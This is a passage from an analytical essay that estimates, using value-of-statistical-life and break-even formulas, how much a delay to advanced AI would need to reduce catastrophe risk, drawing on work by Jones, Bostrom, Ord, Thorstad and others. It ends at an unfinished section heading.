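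In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1% and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Jones values an average American's remaining life at 180 years of consumption, reduces this because people will be older when the danger arrives, and sets γ at 2. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. The table shows the paper's estimates of the best share of GDP to spend each year.

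| Assumption | Share of GDP |
|---|---:|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% without spending | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% without spending | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the length of the period. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in a third. When Jones allowed the risk to be as high as 10% instead of 2%, the average rose to 20.7%.

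All these shares depend on how effectively spending reduces risk. Jones chose a wide range of values for that effectiveness instead of estimating it from the record of safety research. If spending were only a fifth as effective as in the baseline, the best amount to spend would be zero. Very effective spending can also lower the best amount, as in the 12.5% case, because less money is needed to reduce the risk.

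### A problem with the ten-year period

The published spending shares appear too high, because the baseline fails the VSL test that Jones begins with. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs 1.58 years of consumption, or about $88,000 per person at Jones's figure of $56,000 a year. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only $33,000 per person.

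The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model treats ten years of income as one unit but still values a life at 180 units, as if each unit were a single year. If both are measured in years, the first dollar spent on safety in the baseline brings about 42 cents of benefit, so the best amount is zero, and it would be zero in most of the simulations too. Spending becomes worthwhile when the initial risk is above about 2.4%, and at the reference economy's 5% risk, the corrected model supports spending about 8% of GDP a year.

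Someone who thinks the risk is that high can more easily defend the paper's more modest conclusion, that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is usually justified. Spending that much for ten years would cost about $8,500 per person and would break even if it lowered the risk by 0.085 percentage points, which is only about one-sixtieth of a 5% baseline risk.

### Why a safety budget is not a delay

Jones assumes that AI will arrive on time however much people spend on safety, so the spending reduces consumption for ten years but doesn't postpone the boom. A delay does postpone it, and may bring no extra safety if researchers use the year poorly.

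The forty-year income gap costs each person $128,000, about 15 times as much as spending 1% of GDP on safety work for a decade. A government that hasn't funded that work should probably do so first. But some safety work may need time more than money, for example if each experiment depends on the results of the last one. A delay could then reduce risk that a larger budget could not.

In an interview for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026), Jones suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. Governments could do this without persuading every company to wait, although it might slow AI somewhat by making chips more expensive.

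### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit test

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that cheap ways to prevent catastrophes pass governments' usual cost-benefit test quite easily. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates, they put the combined risk at 17% over the next century. If the risk is the same in every decade, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

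They propose measures that would cost the US less than $400 billion over a decade, including prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, and AI safety research. They think these measures together would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe might kill only five people in nine, this would lower each American's risk of death by 0.055 percentage points and save an expected 181,500 American lives.

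With a low VSL of $7 million, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays all the costs at once and gets all the benefit ten years later. Even after discounting at 7% a year, the benefit is $646 billion. About 80% of it, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley consider a 0.5-point reduction in risk more realistic. With that reduction, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

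The argument's weak point is its estimate of how much the measures would reduce risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by saying that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000 worlds that resemble ours. That is plausible, but it is a judgement. Under their most cautious assumptions, the measures would fail the test if they reduced the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points. The AI part is harder to dispute because it would cost at most $10 billion, or about $30 per American.

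A delay is a much more expensive way to reduce risk. At a VSL of $10 million, lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 per person, enough to cover an 8% income gap for about three years. Shulman and Thornley don't claim that their argument supports slowing technology down. They give paying researchers to stop working on risky technologies as an example of a policy that could impose extreme burdens on people today, and they acknowledge that very cautious regulation could deprive people of cures for diseases.

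### Large risks and different incomes

VSLs are estimated from small risks. EPA rules typically lower a person's risk of death by no more than 0.1 percentage points a year. The one-year break-even of 0.03 points is well within that range, but the forty-year figure of 1.28 is not. People can't pay proportionally more to avoid ever larger risks, because they run out of money. *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths* (Hall, Jones and Klenow, 2020) calculates how much of a year's consumption society should be willing to give up to avoid all deaths from the virus. That share rises by less than half, from 28% to 41%, when the assumed mortality rate nearly doubles, from 0.44% to 0.81%.

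For large reductions in risk, the simple formula overstates the value of safety, so it gives a break-even that is too low. The error is probably modest for a delay, because people would bear the cost gradually. Losing 8% of income every year for forty years is easier than giving up three years' income at once.

A VSL also depends on how rich people are. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development recommends $8.5 million for the US and $2.7 million for the world in *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*. Its method gives about $240,000 for Tanzania. If governments added up these values across countries, they would treat one American life as worth about 35 Tanzanian lives. Few people would accept that as a moral principle, though the difference reflects how much people can afford to pay.

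The break-even formula avoids this problem if it compares each country's losses with that country's own VSL. When VSLs are proportional to income, an 8% loss gives the same break-even everywhere. But in poorer countries the VSL may be a smaller multiple of income, so people with little money may reasonably want the boom sooner. Outside the US, the VSL rises slightly more than in proportion to income, according to *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*. Under the steeper relationship that the OECD suggests testing for poorer countries, Tanzania's VSL is only about $127,000, and the break-even there nearly doubles.

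Today's VSL also leaves out how much better life might become. Under log utility, forty years of life during the boom are worth a third more than forty years at today's standard, which lowers the forty-year break-even from 1.28 to about 0.96 points. The VSL leaves out future generations too, because it reflects what people will pay for their own safety. When Jones counts one future generation, the value of survival triples. That would lower the forty-year break-even from 1.28 to about 0.43 points if the income gap closed before those people were born. The drop would be smaller if they were poorer as well.

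### The lives AI might save

Lost income is the only cost of delay in the calculation so far. If AI would also bring better medicine, some people would die because it came a year late. Let m be the resulting rise in an average person's chance of death. The break-even becomes

Δ* = C / VSL + m

The VSL doesn't affect the second term, because that term compares lives with lives. If late medicine raised everyone's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points, the delay would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by an extra 0.1 points. This would raise the forty-year figure only from 1.28 to 1.38, but the one-year figure from 0.03 to 0.13. Leaving out medicine therefore matters most to people who expect the lost income to return quickly.

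This formula counts every death equally. The EPA likewise uses the same VSL regardless of age, and the OECD advises against adjusting the VSL for age. But a catastrophe would kill people who had perhaps forty years left on average, whereas many of those who died waiting for a cure would be old or already ill. If the cure would have given each of them ten more years, counting years of life instead of deaths would divide m by four. If AI could instead give people many more decades, m would be larger, but everyone else would also have more years to lose in a catastrophe.

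## What if only people now alive count?

People who care only about those now alive have a reason to want AI soon, because some of those people will die before it arrives. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) bases the case for speed largely on what AI would do for billions of living people, beginning with faster progress in medicine. If that progress went far enough to end ageing, everyone who died during a one-year delay would lose centuries of life.

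Bostrom supposes that successful AI would give everyone the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, which is between 0.05% and 0.08% a year. A person who always faced that risk would live about another 1,400 years on average. Bostrom thinks this assumption is cautious, because AI might also prevent many of the accidents, infections and suicides that kill young people now.

About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. If each of them lost 1,400 years of life, the average loss across everyone alive would be 10.6 years. The loss of income is much smaller. In the economy that stops growing after forty years, postponing a successful launch reduced each person's wellbeing by 3.2 units, equivalent to about half a year of life at today's standard.

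### One year's deaths in the break-even formula

Let d be the share of people who die during the waiting year, and L the number of years that people can expect to live after a successful launch. For now, every year of life counts equally, however good it is and whenever it comes. Launching immediately is worth (1 − p)L. If the world waits, people first get about one more year, and a share 1 − d of them are still alive at the launch. The two choices are equally good when

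Δ* = [(1 − p)L − 1] / [(1 − d)L] − (1 − p)

With a 5% baseline risk, an L of 1,400 and the actual death rate of 0.757%, this gives

Δ* = 1,329/1,389.4 − 0.95 ≈ 0.0065

or 0.65 percentage points. That is almost the same as the 0.64 points for postponed growth in the reference economy, but only by coincidence.

A simpler version comes close:

Δ* ≈ (1 − p)d − 1/L

The death rate now takes the place that the discount rate had in the simple case. The factor 1 − p appears because an earlier launch saves people only if it succeeds. As in the simple case, a better future can raise the break-even only up to a limit. If people could expect to live 14,000 years instead of 1,400, the break-even would rise only to 0.72 points. A higher baseline risk lowers the break-even, to 0.31 points at a 50% risk and to zero at about 90%.

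Adding these deaths to the reference economy, with its 2% discount rate, raises the break-even for a time shift from 0.64 to 1.3 points under log utility and from 0.10 to 0.76 points under bounded utility, an increase of about two-thirds of a point in both cases. For people who think extra income does little good, the deaths account for nearly all of the loss from waiting.

### The 97% threshold

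Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (about 73) and the median age (a little over 30). If p is the risk of catastrophe and people would live another 1,400 years on average after a successful launch, launching immediately increases life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%.

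Bostrom also calculates the highest acceptable risk for a smaller gain in lifespan and for lives that are better as well as longer:

| Life expectancy after the launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

At a 97% risk, the expected number of years is the same either way, but that doesn't make the risk worth taking. Most people would surely prefer 40 fairly safe years to a 3% chance of 1,400. Like Jones's cutoffs, the threshold also leaves out the option of waiting.

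### Why a death rate of one in 40 gives 2.4 points

To work out the best launch date, Bostrom needs a yearly death rate as well as an average lifespan. The model gives everyone the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year until the launch, since a constant risk of that size leaves people with 40 more years on average. With d at 2.5%, the one-year break-even is

Δ* = 1,329/1,365 − 0.95 ≈ 0.024

or 2.4 percentage points, more than three times the figure from actual deaths.

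The two death rates differ because people's risk of dying rises steeply with age. A ten-year-old will probably live for many decades and is very unlikely to die this year. So the world's population can have 40 years left on average while only one person in 132 dies in the next twelve months. If one in 40 people died each year, 205 million would die in the first year instead of 62 million.

This doesn't affect the choice between now and never, which depends only on the average. It also matters less for a delay of several decades, because the real death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. But only one year's deaths count against a one-year delay, so 0.65 is the better figure for that case.

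Bostrom mentions 170,000 deaths a day in the paper's introduction and explains the 40 years in a footnote, but never compares the death rates that the two figures imply. Correcting the rate strengthens the case for delay. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, some delay is worthwhile when the risk is above about 6%, compared with 19% at the original rate. If the risk starts at 5% and halves each year, the best delay increases from about seven months to more than two years.

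### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom finds that discounting future years favors a later launch if AI only lengthens life, because most of the extra years are far away while a failed launch would kill people now. Discounting favors an earlier launch if AI also improves the quality of life enough, because impatient people want to enjoy the improvement sooner.

The one-year break-even shows where the change happens. If ρ is the discount rate and a year after the launch is q times as good as a year now, then

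Δ* ≈ (1 − p)(d + ρ) − (1/L + ρ)/q

At a 5% baseline risk, each percentage point of discounting adds 0.95 points to the first term. If life after the launch is no better than today, it adds a full point to the second term, so the break-even falls slightly. If life is twice as good, it adds only half a point to the second term, so the break-even rises. Discounting raises the break-even when q is greater than 1/(1 − p), which means life after the launch must be more than about 5% better than today at a 5% risk, and more than twice as good at a 50% risk.

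The table shows the break-even in percentage points at a 5% baseline risk, using the exact formula.

| Quality of life after the launch | Actual deaths, no discounting | Actual deaths, 3% | One in 40, no discounting | One in 40, 3% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| As good as now | 0.65 | 0.51 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Twice as good | 0.69 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Ten times as good | 0.72 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 5.1 |

The last figure is higher than the baseline risk, so the delay would not be worth it even if it made the launch perfectly safe. With the actual death rate and a 3% discount rate, the figure cannot exceed 3.6 points, however much quality improves.

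These numbers are lower if people are cautious about risking their lives. With Bostrom's usual curve, which gives the first years of life more weight than later ones, the 0.65 in the table falls to about 0.46 and the 2.1 falls to about 1.4.

The best launch date in Bostrom's model changes in the same way. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year. The best delay is eight months if only years of life count. It rises to 2.6 years with a 3% discount rate, falls to zero if life after the launch is twice as good, and rises to 1.1 years once caution is included. All these figures assume the one-in-40 death rate and a steady pace of safety work, though a later version of the model lets that pace change.

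### What if AI doesn't end ageing soon?

Nobody knows whether even a superintelligence could stop people ageing, but this doubt lowers the break-even only modestly unless the chance of success is very small. If a successful launch has a 10% chance of ending ageing, and people otherwise live out their ordinary 40 years, the break-even falls from 0.65 to about 0.50 points. The delay then loses far fewer expected years of life, but a catastrophe would also destroy far fewer. At a 1% chance, the break-even is about 0.08 points.

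A cure that is certain but slow raises the break-even instead. If it came twenty years after the launch, a one-year delay would mean that people who died in the twenty-first year missed it, and by then today's population would be older and dying at a higher rate. Suppose that 80% of people now alive would live to see the cure without a delay, and that 1% of today's population would die during the extra year. The delay would then have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by about 1.1 percentage points to break even. Slow clinical trials therefore don't make a delay easier to justify if only people now alive count, unless the trials take so long that hardly any of those people would benefit.

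Better medicine from another source would be a much stronger reason to wait. If other research brought the death rate down to one in 1,400 before the launch, a year's delay would cause almost no extra deaths. Bostrom's example is less extreme. If people were confident that the pace of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, 50 years of safety work would expose them to no more risk of death than ten years of waiting does now.

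Bostrom acknowledges that such a breakthrough could postpone the best launch date considerably, but doesn't estimate how likely it is. This gap in the argument about how long to wait matters more for delays of decades than for a single year, since almost nobody expects ordinary medicine to abolish ageing within a year.

### How much risk per year of delay?

In May 2025, several people on LessWrong tried to say directly how much a year of delay would have to lower the risk. Their discussion followed Grace (2025), in *Winning the power to lose*, which argues that people who want to speed up AI and people who want caution will mostly win or lose together. Matthew Barnett replied that they often disagree about values as well as facts, such as how bad it would be if a delay let people's ageing parents die. These are the figures they proposed, in percentage points:

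| Person | Required reduction | What it represents |
|---|---:|---|
| Logan Riggs | 1 | The break-even if everyone now alive counts equally |
| Matthew Barnett | Closer to 1 than 0.1 | The "common sense" view |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 0.1 | Greenblatt's own view, including the risk of wars and other shocks while waiting |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 0.002 | Greenblatt's own view if deaths are the only cost of waiting |
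| habryka | 0.01 | What society would endorse |

Riggs based the figure on about 1% of people dying each year. It is slightly too high, because the rate is 0.76% and an earlier launch saves nobody if it fails. At the 10% risk Riggs expects, the formula gives 0.61 points. Riggs added that someone who cared mostly about their own young children would accept a year's delay if it cut the risk by 0.1 points, or possibly even 0.02.

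Greenblatt's lower figure, 0.1, is far below the death rate because Greenblatt cares mainly about the long-run future. It allows for roughly a 1% chance each year of a shock such as a nuclear war, which might leave AI in the hands of worse governments. Habryka first thought 0.1 was far too high, doubting that any government would knowingly accept a 0.1% risk of extinction to get AI a year sooner. Habryka agreed that the figure made sense after Greenblatt explained that it included outside shocks.

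Barnett and Greenblatt also disagreed about what most people value. Barnett pointed out that societies spend heavily on healthcare and very little on preventing extinction. Greenblatt answered that they spend even less on research into ageing, and guessed that the common-sense figure was nearer 0.1, because people care more about their children growing up than about living past a normal old age. Barnett replied that much of ordinary medicine already aims to keep older people alive. Healthcare spending is weak evidence either way, because patients don't have to choose between treatment and humanity's survival.

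Only Riggs's figure is a break-even point that counts everyone now alive and nobody else. The other figures also depend on the long-run future, outside dangers or guesses about public opinion, so the 500-fold range greatly overstates how much people disagree about the deaths alone.

### Would accepting 1% a year lead to extinction?

One objection to Riggs's rule is that a society which accepted a 1% risk of extinction every year would probably not last a century. Its chance of lasting that long would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

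But the rule is for deciding when to stop waiting and take a risk that people take once, not for taking a new 1% risk each year. Suppose the danger of a launch is 10% now and would fall to 7% next year, 5% the year after and 4.5% the year after that. Under a one-point rule, the world waits two years and launches at 5%, because a third year would reduce the danger by only half a point. If the launch succeeds, there is no remaining risk to weigh against delay. The danger would add up only if each success led to another gamble of the same kind.

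The objection has more force when the risk is high and falls slowly. If the risk starts at 60% and falls by half a percentage point a year, a fixed one-point rule means launching immediately, with a 60% chance of killing everyone. Under the full formula, the break-even reduction at a 60% baseline risk is only 0.23 points, because most of the people whom an early launch might save would die in the launch instead. Half a point exceeds that, so waiting at least a year is worthwhile. The one-point rule is a rough guide when the risk is small, but it can lead to a dangerously early launch when the risk is large.

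### The old and the young

The 0.65 points is an average over people with very different chances of dying soon. Putting one person's death rate into the formula gives that person's break-even. In the discussion of Grace's post, Greenblatt puts the yearly rate for Americans in their thirties at 0.25%, which gives a break-even of about 0.17 points. For someone with a 5% chance of dying within the year, the break-even is 4.9 points, so a delay would have to remove nearly all of a 5% baseline risk of catastrophe. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country loses almost nothing by waiting, because AI would not lower their death rate for many years.

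Most deaths occur among a fairly small number of old and ill people, which raises the average death rate above what most people face. For their own survival, most people would therefore do better under a more cautious policy than 0.65 points implies. If everyone voted purely out of self-interest, that policy would probably win, even though it would be worse for the old.

Bostrom argues that if policy should favour the worst off, the old deserve extra weight because they have the least time left. Many of the sick and the poor also have little time left, and they have less to lose. One objection is that an 80-year-old has already had more life than a child. Bostrom answers with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30, but a single dose of a drug would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to prefer the 10-year-old merely for having lived fewer years.

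Another objection is that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. If so, the best launch date would be much later, because AI would have less to offer the old and could kill the young before they have had a full life. Bostrom suspects that this view appeals to people because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which AI might remove. Even now, most very old people want to live. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is a good answer to the idea that life after 70 has little value, but it doesn't show that someone's eight-hundredth year would be worth as much as their thirtieth.

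Family ties also complicate the conflict. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. A more worrying possibility is that leaders keep postponing the launch. The people in charge are usually neither very old nor very sick, so each new group of leaders could find it in their own interest to delay again, while the people who most need the launch die.

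### Risking everyone's life without asking

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, says the prospect of policymakers reading Bostrom's paper gives him nightmares. He objects partly that it counts only people alive today, when Bostrom's earlier work did much to draw attention to future generations. Bostrom admits this limit. A note above the online version says that deciding which date is best would require considering other important factors, and that the planned analysis of them might never be done. Haggstrom expected this defence and rejects it, because he thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first.

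Haggstrom also doubts that the model reflects what living people want. Most people would probably find it absurd to be asked how great a risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. Many also care about what happens after their deaths, which a calculation based on their own years of life leaves out. People's first reactions to such a strange offer may not be a reliable guide, but a longer expected lifespan is not enough to justify overriding them.

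Haggstrom's strongest objection is that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. David Patterson made a similar point under Grace's post. He imagined injecting a friend's six-year-old daughter with a drug that had a 10% chance of killing her and a 50% chance of letting her live to 200. The drug would raise her life expectancy, but her mother would be rightly furious.

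Bostrom's general answer is that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy. The paper also lists many ways in which a pause could go wrong, such as driving research into secret military projects or becoming a permanent ban. This addresses the charge of recklessness better than the objection about consent, because a break-even figure can help people decide what to agree to but is no substitute for their agreement. The victims of a delay never consented either, though people who die of old age during a pause are in a different position from people killed by a new machine. Anyone who thinks a death caused by AI is twice as bad as a death from waiting should roughly halve the break-even of 0.65 points.

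Another criticism starts from Bostrom's suggestion that p can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. In the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call the certain killing monstrous. Yet the gamble looks even worse to anyone who cares even slightly about the future, because the 3% who survive the killing could have children.

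The comparison isn't quite fair, because deliberately killing people differs from allowing a dangerous technology, and the second bargain would leave people with extremely unequal lives. But the comparison still shows how much the 97% figure depends on counting only the years lived by people who already exist.

### Children not yet born

In a comment on Grace's post, MichaelDickens pointed out that Riggs's figure holds only for someone who gives no weight to people not yet born. Riggs agreed, and said that valuing them would drastically lower the required reduction in risk. Barnett resisted giving future people the same standing as the living, arguing that they are only potential people whose existence depends on our choices.

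Babies born during the waiting year are a borderline case because they will be born if the launch is delayed or if an immediate launch succeeds, but not if an immediate launch kills everyone. About twice as many people are born each year as die, but counting the newborns equally lowers the break-even only slightly, from 0.65 to 0.64 points. It falls because nearly all of them would still be alive for a launch a year later.

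Counting later generations makes a bigger difference. A one-year delay doesn't harm them if ageing has ended before they are born, but a catastrophe would deprive them of their whole lives. Suppose we count one future person for each person now alive, with the same 1,400 years ahead of them. The deaths during the year of delay are the same as before, but a catastrophe destroys twice as much life, so the break-even falls to about 0.33 points. If we count nine future people for each living one, it falls to about 0.07.

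## What if the whole long-run future counts?

Counting nine future people for each living one lowered the break-even risk reduction from 0.65 to about 0.07 percentage points. An impersonal view counts everyone who will ever live, and future people could outnumber the living by vastly more than nine to one. Bostrom left this view out of the paper on launch dates, but he had explored it in a 2003 essay, *Astronomical Waste*, about how much humanity loses by settling space later than it could. Advanced AI would probably bring space settlement closer, so delaying AI by a year might also delay settlement by a year.

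### Ten trillion lives a second

Bostrom starts from the fact that stars are burning now and nobody is using their energy. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has perhaps 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each one, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. If each person lived about a century, then each century of delay would mean that 10²³ people never live. A century has about three billion seconds, so the loss is around 30 trillion lives a second. Bostrom gives a more cautious figure of over ten trillion.

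The figure is far larger if minds can run on computers. Bostrom estimates that the energy of one star could power 10⁴² operations a second and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. Each star could then support 10²⁵ minds, and a second's delay would mean about 10²⁹ fewer lives.

Bostrom concludes that reducing risk matters more than speed, even though this sounds like an overwhelming argument for speed. A year of delay loses one year's worth of lives, while a catastrophe loses the lives of every year for as long as the galaxies last, which is billions of years. If they last one billion years, 1% of the future is ten million years, so cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. Bostrom says "over 10 million" because the future may well be longer. Dividing one percentage point by ten million years gives a break-even risk reduction of one in a billion, or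 0.0000001 percentage points, for each year of delay.

The number of lives lost each second does not affect this result, because it multiplies the losses from delay and from catastrophe equally. Someone who thinks simulated minds are impossible gets the same break-even point as someone who expects 10³⁸ of them.

### One year divided by the length of the future

The same reasoning works for a future of any length. Suppose that every year after a successful launch is worth v, and that humanity's future ends T years from now whether or not the world waits. Launching now is worth (1 − p)vT. Waiting brings the waiting year, worth y, and then a launch with one fewer good year to follow it:

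y + (1 − p + Δ)v(T − 1)

The two are equal when

Δ* = (1 − p − y/v) / (T − 1)

If the baseline risk is small and life after the launch is much better than life now, the top of the fraction is close to one. The break-even is then roughly

Δ* ≈ 1/T

or one year divided by the length of the future. A million-year future gives Ord's figure of one in a million, and a billion-year future gives Bostrom's one in a billion.

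The rule assumes that humanity spends most of its future on a long plateau, where one year is about as good as another. Ord points out that speed could compete with safety if the final years were far better than the average year, or if value rose to a high but very brief peak. Neither seems likely to change the answer by much. For example, a civilisation spreading through space in all directions might gain resources in proportion to the cube of the time since it set out. If value grew this way until the end, the final year would be four times as good as the average one, and the break-even for a million-year future would be four in a million.

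The rule doesn't cover a permanent loss of income, which recurs every year.

### What cosmic expansion takes away

The rule also assumes that a civilisation that starts a year late loses a year's worth of value. But it might be able to store resources for later use, in which case it would lose only those that had moved out of reach during the delay. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates how fast resources move out of reach. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, even a signal sent today at the speed of light could only ever reach the galaxies now within 16.5 billion light-years, of which there are about 20 billion.

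Each year this distance shrinks by about one light-year. When the radius of a sphere shrinks by a small proportion, its volume shrinks by three times that proportion, so the yearly loss is 3/16.5 billion, or roughly one part in five billion. That is about three galaxies a year. Losing 0.02% of the reachable galaxies would take a million years, and losing 20% would take a billion years.

Ord (2020) argues in *The precipice* that the relative loss is what matters. A year of delay would lose three galaxies, while a catastrophe that ended civilisation would lose all 20 billion. The delay therefore breaks even if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by about one in five billion, or 0.00000002 percentage points. At that rate, a reduction of one percentage point would be worth about 50 million years of delay. An encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, reaches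 a similar figure by a cruder route. The universe is about ten billion years old, so it would be surprising if its resources were decaying by much more than one part in ten billion a year.

The proportion lost each year hardly depends on how fast spaceships can travel, as long as they reach at least 2% of the speed of light. It does depend on the expansion of space continuing to accelerate, as the standard theory predicts, though Ord acknowledges that some evidence casts doubt on this. He also notes that benefits other than safety could justify a delay. An extra year would be worthwhile if it made the eventual civilisation better by one part in five billion.

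### If the danger never passes

All these figures assume that humanity will last a very long time if it survives the launch of AI. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, points out that this assumption is hard to reconcile with the belief, often held alongside it, that the risk of extinction is high. In the paper's simplest model, every century is equally valuable and humanity has the same chance r of dying out in each one. The expected future is then worth (1 − r)/r centuries, or four centuries if r is 20%. Removing one percentage point of this century's risk is worth 0.01/r centuries, which is five years at the same r, compared with the ten million years in Bostrom's essay.

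A constant yearly risk shortens humanity's expected future and so raises the break-even. At 0.1% a year, humanity would last another 1,000 years on average. The table shows the effect on the break-even, in percentage points, assuming a 5% baseline risk at launch and the same yearly risk before and after launch. The last column uses the reference economy with growth that stops after 40 years.

| Constant risk of extinction | Expected length of the future | Break-even if the future is far better than today | Break-even with the income ceiling |
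|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% a century | 450 years | 0.21 | 0.059 |
| 0.1% a year | 1,000 years | 0.095 | 0.027 |
| 0.1% a century | 100,000 years | 0.00095 | 0.00027 |
| 0.01% a century | 1 million years | 0.000095 | 0.000027 |

A yearly risk of 0.1% makes the break-even about 1,000 times as high as it is for a million-year future, but still well below the 0.65 points for people now alive.

Thorstad also considers futures that keep getting better. If value grows with the square of time, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth 4.5 centuries instead of a tenth of a century. Such growth makes safety far more valuable, but it increases the loss from waiting just as much, so at 0.1% a year the break-even still can't exceed 0.095 points.

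Safety work done during the delay might also reduce later dangers. Thorstad doubts that anything people do now could lower risk in the very distant future. But if humanity is expected to last only 1,000 years, lowering the yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.0999% would add one year to its expected future. That would make up for the one-year delay even if the launch itself is no safer.

### The time of perils

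People who believe that the risk is high and the future is long usually reply that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control that power. If it survives this period, it may be safe for a very long time.

Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century after that. Humanity then has a 64% chance of surviving the dangerous period, its expected future is about 64,000 years, and the break-even falls from 0.21 to 0.0015 percentage points. The break-even is higher if the dangerous period lasts longer. At 20 centuries, the chance of surviving it is about 1% and the break-even is 0.06 points. At 50 centuries, there is almost no chance of surviving it, and the break-even is back at 0.21 points.

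A later version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*, compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving it. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad examines three reasons to expect the danger to pass soon and finds none of them strong enough. The first is that humanity will become wiser, for example by uniting against shared threats. But a united world would have only twenty times as much at stake as a country with 5% of the world's people, and less than seven times as much as India or China. The second comes from an early version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work, in which richer societies spend more on safety until the risk almost disappears. Thorstad objects that the risk in this model comes from consumption,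 while most of the feared dangers come from technology, and that the model assumes societies spend their money wisely.

The third is that humanity will spread to other planets. This would protect it from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total risk of natural extinction this century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole. In the paper on cosmic expansion, Ord also warns that wars and ideologies could spread between settlements until groups of galaxies become isolated from each other, in about 150 billion years.

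These are good reasons to doubt that safety is coming soon, but doubt alone doesn't make the break-even high again. Someone who is 90% sure that the risk will stay at 20% a century forever, and gives a 10% chance to a million-year future, should expect the future to last about 100,000 years on average. The long possibility accounts for nearly all of that average, and the break-even is 0.00095 points. To get a figure as high as 0.07, they would have to put the chance of the million-year future at about one in 1,000. Thorstad's objection is therefore strongest for people who are nearly certain that the danger will never end, or who refuse to let small chances of an enormous future decide what to do.

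The reply also gives a reason against delay if AI is what ends the danger. Thorstad sets this possibility aside, but if a safe superintelligence would end all other dangers, as in Binder's model, a year's delay means another year of exposure to them. If those dangers were 20% a century, or about 0.22% a year, the delay would have to reduce the launch risk by 0.21 percentage points, even if perfect safety followed for a billion years. The true figure should be lower, since AI itself accounts for much of the risk that worries pessimists. But anyone who relies on AI to make the future safe can't also use a break-even of one in a million.

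### If AI systems inherit the future

Barnett objects that Bostrom's argument fits an asteroid better than it fits AI. An asteroid could leave the Earth almost lifeless, whereas AI systems that killed everyone would presumably survive, build a civilisation and perhaps settle the galaxies themselves. Barnett calls this a catastrophe of replacement, which would be a disaster for eight billion people but would not leave the future empty.

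How much the long-run future matters depends on how good the AI civilisation would be. If it were 90% as valuable as the human one, preventing a takeover would save only a tenth of the future's value, and the break-even risk reduction for a million-year future would rise to about ten in a million. At 99%, it would be about 100 in a million, or 0.01 percentage points. The long run would have no effect on the break-even only if the two civilisations were equally good in expectation.

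Barnett defends something close to this by arguing that nobody can predict effects over billions of years, and that there is no reason to think only biological minds can have moral value. A commenter, Charlie Guthmann, replied that a single misaligned AI would probably be worse than humans at turning resources into wellbeing. Guthmann's guess seems better, because even if machines can be conscious, an AI that took over might have no interest in creating minds that enjoy their lives. People who kept control could still choose to create such minds, or to hand the future to machines if that proved best.

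Barnett also says that a delay must do more than put off an inevitable transition to a world run by AI. This is fair, because a year's work that only postponed a takeover would not count as reducing the risk, however much safer the launch looked.

### What if the future is bad?

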